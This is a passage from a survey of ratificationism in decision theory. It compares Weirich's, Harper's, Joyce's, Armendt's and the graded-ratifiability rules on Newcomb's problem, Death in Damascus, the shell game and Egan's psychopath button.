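3. If some A₃ opposes A₂, there is no path from A₃ to A₂. There is no path from A₃ to A₁ either, because the agent could extend it by the step from A₁ to A₂. So neither A₁ nor A₂ opposes A₃.
4. Each further act in the series is likewise one that none of the earlier acts opposes. With finitely many acts the series must stop, and the last act in it is unopposed.

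The agent can then choose an unopposed act with the highest backtracking expected utility. Harper's rule has no such guarantee for pure acts.

### How the rules compare

In the version of Death in Damascus with five extra points for staying, going looks better if the man assumes that he stays (0 against −95). If he assumes that he goes, staying looks better (5 against −100). Each act gives him a reason to switch to the other and then back again, so both are unopposed. Weirich's rule recommends staying because it has the higher backtracking utility, −95 against −100. In the original story the two cities are equally bad, so the rule permits either.

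In the shell game, shells 2 and 3 lead to each other, so both pass the first step, as does shell 1, the ratifiable one. When the predictor has foreseen the choice, shells 1, 2 and 3 pay $0.10, $10 and $20, so the agent should take shell 3. In the Nice Demon, both acts pass the first step, and the agent should choose B because it yields 2 and the other act yields 1.

The first step makes a difference in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whichever choice the agent assumes, so there is no path back to taking one. Taking both boxes therefore opposes taking one, and the agent discards one-boxing before the million in its favour can affect the decision.

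| Problem | Harper's rule, pure acts only | Harper's rule, with mixed acts | Weirich's rule, pure acts only | Evidential theory, pure acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Damascus, +5 for staying | No recommendation | A mixture at or near half-half | Stay | Stay |
| Nice Demon | A if p is above ⅔, B if below | The same | B | B |
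| Shell game | Shell 1 | A mixture of shells 2 and 3, unless a prediction of shell 1 is almost certain | Shell 3 | Shell 3 |

Weirich's rule differs from evidential decision theory in only one row, the one that had led people to adopt causal decision theory. In the 1988 abstract, he acknowledges that he is stepping "outside the confines of pure causal decision theory" to obtain a completely general method.

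Weirich still disagrees with Harper when the agent can randomise. Suppose the agent in the shell game may also choose Harper's mixture, with ⅔ on shell 2 and ⅓ on shell 3, or another mixture with 0.48 on shell 2 and 0.52 on shell 3. Suppose also that the predictor's probabilities match whichever mixture she chooses. Harper's mixture is then worth $73.33 and is ratifiable. The other mixture is worth about $82.59 but is unratifiable, because given that she chooses it, shell 2 alone would be worth $108.80.

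Under Weirich's definition, the second mixture is nevertheless unopposed. If the agent assumes she will choose it, only shell 2 and Harper's mixture look better, and both lead back to it. The step back from shell 2 is an improvement. The step back from Harper's mixture is a tie, which a path may include, because every mixture of shells 2 and 3 is equally good if she assumes she will choose Harper's. The second mixture also has the highest backtracking utility, so Weirich's rule selects it over a good ratifiable act. Harper would object that the agent would want to change her mind as soon as she had chosen.

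### Choosing a dominated act

One act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state. Causal decision theorists rely on this idea when they recommend taking both boxes, provided that the acts do not influence the states. Rabinowicz (1989), in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, argued that Weirich's rule conflicts with it. A problem with three acts and an accurate predictor brings out the conflict:

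| | Predicts A | Predicts A′ | Predicts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Choose A′ | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Choose C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A′ pays exactly 1 more than A whatever the predictor has done. Assuming the agent chooses A, A′ therefore looks better, by 11 to 10. Assuming she chooses A′, C looks better, by 2 to 1. Assuming she chooses C, A looks better than C, by 5 to 0. This sequence leads back to A, so A′ does not oppose A. The other two acts are also unopposed. Their backtracking utilities are 1 for A′ and 0 for C, while A has 10, so Weirich's rule recommends A.

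Without C, this is a small version of Newcomb's problem. A is like taking one box, A′ is like taking both, and Weirich's rule recommends A′ because no path leads from A′ back to A. If C is added, the rule recommends A instead, even though C is worth nothing to an agent who chooses it and the rule does not recommend C. This is a serious problem for the rule, because its first step was supposed to prevent the agent from giving up a sure gain for a more welcome prediction.

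Harper's rule cannot go wrong in this way. A dominated act is never ratifiable, because the act that dominates it is better on any assumption about what the agent chooses. The path back to A is also odd because, on the assumption of C, the agent moves to A for a payoff of 5 when A′ would give her 6. Weirich's definition allows this move because it requires only that A be at least as good as C.

Rabinowicz kept the general form of Weirich's proposal but replaced its stability condition, which he calls "weak" stability, with a somewhat stronger one, "moderate" stability. He proves that this change removes the conflict with dominance. Every fully stable act is still moderately stable. In the three-act problem, A would be chosen at the second step if it passed the first, so it must now fail the first.

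## Must a rational choice be ratifiable, and can randomising always supply one?

Harper could insist on ratifiable choices because he thought a mixed act would usually provide one. Weirich objected that an agent may have no mixed acts available. Later writers have worked out when mixing provides a ratifiable choice, and several of them also doubt that a rational choice has to be ratifiable.

### When randomising fails

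In his 1990 paper, Skyrms accepts that there is a ratifiable act if randomising does not itself reduce the agent's utility and the choice of a mixture is uncorrelated with the state of the world. But he says that nobody is entitled to assume these conditions hold. Randomising might reduce the agent's utility so much that any pure act is better. A predictor might foresee that the agent will randomise. It might even foresee how the device will fall, which Harper had assumed Death could not do.

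Even a small penalty for randomising can leave no option ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, tossing the coin is only as good as choosing either city outright, so if tossing it lowers the man's utility by 0.01, simply staying in Damascus is better.

In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. The usual equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability ⅓. If there is any penalty for randomising, a player does better to pick a best reply to the opponent's most likely move and avoid the penalty. Neither player then randomises, but the game has no equilibrium without randomising. Harper dismisses such problems, but Halpern replies that a penalty for randomising is not pathological, because randomising takes mental effort.

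His other example has no charge. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in a red box or a blue box, whichever he predicts the agent will not take. Neither pure act is ratifiable, because an agent who assumes that she will take one box should expect the money to be in the other. The predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees that the agent will randomise. An agent who assumes that she will randomise should therefore prefer to take the red box, so no mixed act is ratifiable either.

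### When a ratifiable act must exist

Halpern proves that a problem with finitely many pure acts and states has a ratifiable act, pure or mixed, if it meets two conditions:

1. Randomising is free. In every state, a mixture gives the agent the results of its pure acts with the device's probabilities, and nothing else.
2. Randomising is not evidence in its own right. If a mixture gives A probability x and B probability 1 − x, then P(S | mixture) = x × P(S | A) + (1 − x) × P(S | B) for every state S.

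The second condition is a general form of the assumption, in Harper's treatment of the shell game, that the predictor's probabilities match the agent's.

The proof is easiest to see with two acts, A and B. How much better A is than B depends on which mixture we assume the agent chooses. Under the two conditions, this difference changes continuously as x, the mixture's probability of A, goes from 0 to 1. If neither pure act is ratifiable, A is better when x is 0 and B is better when x is 1, so the difference is zero at some point in between. If the agent chooses the mixture at that point, A, B and every mixture of them are equally good, so the chosen mixture is ratifiable.

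For more than two acts, Halpern uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. He pairs each mixture with the set of acts that look best assuming the agent chooses that mixture. The theorem guarantees that at least one mixture belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. The argument fails in the red-box example because the difference in value between red and blue jumps. Red is better by $1,000 for every mixture, however close to pure red, but blue is better by $1,000 at pure red.

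These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the version of Death in Damascus with five extra points for staying, a 50-50 mixture of staying and leaving is ratifiable if Death replies with his own equilibrium mixture, even though that reply violates the second condition.

In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz considers whether an agent's options are really mental states, such as deciding to go to Aleppo. Being undecided between the cities would then also be an option, and it would work like a mixture without needing a coin, so mixtures would be available to everyone. He finds the idea attractive but is not convinced, since someone could punish indecision just as they could punish the use of a coin.

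### What ratifiability guarantees

Skyrms also proved a result in favour of ratifiable acts. Suppose deliberation ends with the agent certain that she will do A, and A was ratifiable for some time leading up to that moment. Suppose also that her probabilities for the states, given each act, changed continuously. Then A has the highest causal expected utility at the moment she becomes certain that she will do it.

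The proof is by contradiction. Once she is certain of A, assuming A changes none of her beliefs, so if some B were better than A at that moment, it would also be better on the assumption of A. By continuity, B would also have been better on that assumption slightly earlier, which contradicts the premise that A was ratifiable then.

An agent who follows a ratifiable plan will therefore not find, as she acts, that she prefers something else. But the result does not show that she chose well among the ratifiable acts, or that a ratifiable act is better than an unratifiable one. Joyce discusses an example from Anil Gupta in which the options are a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined towards cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, people inclined towards cigarettes would be slightly better off with cigars, and both would be much worse off with nothing. Only abstaining is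 ratifiable, yet someone with a strong urge to smoke expects abstaining to turn out horribly.

Skyrms also shows that if an agent knows that she will maximise causal expected utility after taking in whatever she learns, and knows which act she will choose in each case, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. The act she chooses is best given each piece of information that would lead her to choose it. It is therefore also best given only that one of those pieces is true, and so it is best given that she chooses it. So nobody can have this much self-knowledge in a problem with no ratifiable act. Skyrms advises an agent who recognises such a problem that she "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the act with the highest current expected utility, even though she expects to regret it. He credits this advice to Rabinowicz.

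### Wishful acting

Rabinowicz had objections to stability requirements in general, besides the conflict between Weirich's rule and dominance. One was that they violate a condition he called "indifference", under which two acts are equally choiceworthy if they lead to the same outcome in every state.

Suppose that a brass key and a steel key open the same drawer, an iron key opens a cupboard, and the agent may use only one key. An accurate predictor has put $1 in the drawer if he foresaw her using the brass key, and in the cupboard if he foresaw her using either of the others. Assuming she uses the brass key, the money is in the drawer, so the brass key is ratifiable. Assuming she uses the steel key, the money is in the cupboard and the iron key would be better, so the steel key is not ratifiable. Yet the brass and steel keys give the same outcome wherever the money is. Weirich's weaker requirement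 also excludes the steel key, because no path leads back to it from the iron key.

Rabinowicz also charged that heeding any demand for stability is a form of "wishful acting", and the example of the keys suggests why. The agent can prefer the brass key to the steel one only because brass goes with a full drawer, and she has no influence over whether the drawer is full. Harper could answer that settling on the steel key gives her evidence that the drawer is empty. That evidence is a reason to prefer the iron key to the steel one, but it is hard to see how it makes the brass key any better than the steel one.

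### The psychopath button

Much of the later debate concerns a case that Andy Egan published in 2007. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths, or do nothing. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you would much rather live with them than die. You are fairly confident that you are not a psychopath, and also fairly confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Some illustrative utilities are:

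| | You are not a psychopath | You are a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | −90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is your probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 100p. Let p be 0.05 at first, 0.9 on the assumption that you press, and 0.01 on the assumption that you do nothing. Pressing then has a causal expected utility of 5, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But pressing is worth −80 on the assumption that you press and 9 on the assumption that you do nothing, so neither act is ratifiable. Most people nevertheless think that you should leave the button alone.

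Mixing may not supply a ratifiable option. Under Halpern's second condition, pressing with a probability of about 0.1 is ratifiable. But a person who would leave the death of all psychopaths to a chance device may well be a psychopath. If choosing any such mixture is as strong a sign of psychopathy as pressing, p is 0.9 for all of them, doing nothing is better than each, and no option is ratifiable.

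Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, acknowledges that a strict ratifiability requirement leaves you with no permissible act here, but he defends the requirement on other grounds, to do with free evidence. In a case he adapts from Maher, a psychologist has hidden a coin in a black box, heads up if he predicted that you would look in a white box. You may bet that the coin is heads up, winning 1 if it is and losing 2 if it isn't. The predictions are right 70 per cent of the time, you are equally likely to look or not, and what you see in the white box is no evidence about what is in the black one.

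If you look, your probability for heads will rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and you will bet. By your present beliefs, that bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so causal decision theory forbids you to look, even though looking is free. Given that you look, however, the bet is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so looking is ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under plausible assumptions, gathering free evidence is always ratifiable. The advantage of using ratifiability is modest in this example, because not looking is ratifiable too.

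### Is the rule unnecessary?

Joyce denies that causal decision theory tells you to press the button straight away. He compares Egan's reasoning to that of a blackjack player who decides whether to take another card without looking at her face-down card. She can calculate an expected payoff, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could easily look first. Joyce's principle of Full Information is that agents should act on their expected utilities only when their beliefs reflect all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause.

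Joyce works through another of Egan's cases, but his argument also applies to the button. When you notice that pressing is worth 5, you become more inclined to press. This is evidence that you are a psychopath, so it lowers the value of pressing. You have used all the evidence only when p, your probability that you are a psychopath, reaches 0.1 and both acts are worth 0. At that point your probability of pressing is about 0.101. He concludes that you may press, do nothing, or choose any mixture of the two.

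You will regret either act, but Joyce argues that the expected utilities already take this into account. The utility of pressing is an average over the decisions that you might make:

U(press) = P(press) × U_press(press) + P(nothing) × U_nothing(press)

= 0.101 × (−80) + 0.899 × 9 ≈ 0

Pressing is unratifiable because of the −80, which the sum already includes. Forbidding pressing because it is unratifiable would count the −80 twice. Similarly, a mixture deserves no extra credit for being ratifiable.

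On his view, foreseen regret matters when it changes what you expect now. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating a very hot pepper, the warning lowers the expected utility of eating it. But at p = 0.1, you think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the facts would justify your regret at pressing.

This argument works only if you are still undecided. Someone who has irrevocably decided to press has much stronger evidence that she is about to die. Joyce replies that she gets this evidence too late to use it. He also gives little weight to the intuition against the risky act, which he suspects is partly status quo bias.

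Armendt agrees that causal decision theory needs no ratifiability rule, but he does not require deliberation to reach an equilibrium either. At each moment, the theory endorses the act that is best given the agent's current beliefs. In the button case, this means pressing at first, and doing nothing once p rises above 0.1. He thinks intuitions like Egan's come from taking one step of deliberation and then stopping for no reason. Since deliberation can take time and effort, an agent may rationally act before it settles, and an agent who sees that it is heading for a tie can just pick one of the tied options.

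A case in Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* is a bigger problem for Armendt's theory than for Joyce's. Door P always pays $100 and door X always costs $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would choose X, and otherwise nothing. If you are more than about 99 per cent sure that you will choose X, Q has the highest causal expected utility. Armendt's theory then endorses Q, although you are certain to get nothing if you choose it. On Joyce's view, you should keep deliberating. As you become less confident that you will choose X, Q's expected utility falls, and you end up choosing P.

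### Degrees of ratifiability

David James Barnett's "Graded Ratifiability" (2022) offers a way to avoid pressing without leaving you with no permissible act. It asks how far each act falls short, or how comfortably it passes. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, states the rule for two options, which he and Abelard Podgorski have also defended:

R(A, B) = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

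Choose A if R(A, B) is greater than R(B, A).

Pressing scores −80 and doing nothing scores −9, so you should do nothing, no matter how likely you think you are to press. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores +1,000 and taking one scores −1,000.

Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that graded ratifiability can forbid people to choose what they know to be best. Gallow's illustration has the same payoffs as the Nice Demon. Amelia's fairy godfather has put $1 in envelope *a* if he predicted that she would take *a*, or $2 in envelope *b* if he predicted *b*. Amelia knows that she will take *a* and that the prediction is correct, so she can deduce that *a* contains $1 and *b* is empty. But *a* scores 1 and *b* scores 2, so the rule requires her to take *b*. The objection also applies to Weirich's rule, which selects *b* too.

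Gallow replies that orthodox causal decision theory violates the same principle. Suppose that Casey is 99.9 per cent sure, and in fact knows, that he will take envelope *c*. If an accurate predictor foresaw this, *c* contains $1; otherwise, envelope *d* contains $1,000. Envelope *d* has the higher causal expected utility ($1 against $0.999), although Casey knows that *c* is better. Gallow concludes that it can be irrational to choose what you know to be best, just as it can be rational to buy insurance that you know you will not need.

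The insurance comparison fits Casey better than Amelia. The small chance that he is wrong is worth a dollar to him, so *d* comes out ahead. If Amelia is 99.9 per cent sure that she will take *a*, the chance that she is wrong makes *b* worth only $0.002, but graded ratifiability still requires her to take *b*.

Spencer's own theory follows the agent's current beliefs in Amelia's case and rejects pressing in Egan's. The positions compare as follows:

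| Position | Psychopath button | Nice Demon, when A is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Harper, pure acts only | No recommendation | A |
| Weirich | Do nothing | B |
| Joyce | Either | A |
| Armendt | Press at first, then do nothing if p rises above 0.1 | A |
| Graded ratifiability | Do nothing | B |
| Spencer | Do nothing | A |

### The price of stable advice

The advice of graded ratifiability does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. Gallow calls theories with this property stable, and he proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the agent's choice has no influence on whether some event E happens, and two acts are equally rational if E does not happen. Under the principle, she can then compare the acts by considering only the case in which E happens.

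The conflict shows up in two problems in which a predictor puts $1 in whichever of boxes A and B you are not going to take:

- In the first problem, there is a 10 per cent chance that he makes no prediction and puts the dollar in A. If he makes a prediction, the boxes are on a par. If he does not, A is better. By the principle, A is the more rational choice.
- In the second, he always makes a prediction, but one time in five when he foresees A he puts 50 cents in each box instead. In that event your choice makes no difference, and otherwise the boxes are on a par. By the principle, A and B are equally rational.

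In both problems, A is worth 0.1 and B 0.9 if you assume you will take A, while A is worth 1 and B 0 if you assume you will take B. Gallow argues that for a risk-neutral agent, a stable theory can depend only on these four numbers. Such a theory must therefore treat the two problems alike, but the principle requires it to treat them differently.

Gallow prefers stability and would give up the principle. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies the principle, so its defenders can keep it and give up stability instead. The psychopath button illustrates what graded ratifiability loses. Suppose that nine in ten people who press turn out to have a disconnected button, and that people who don't press always have a working one. Pressing now scores −8 instead of −80, while doing nothing still scores −9, so under the rule you should press. But you have no reason to press a disconnected button, and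 pressing a working one is as likely to kill you as before.
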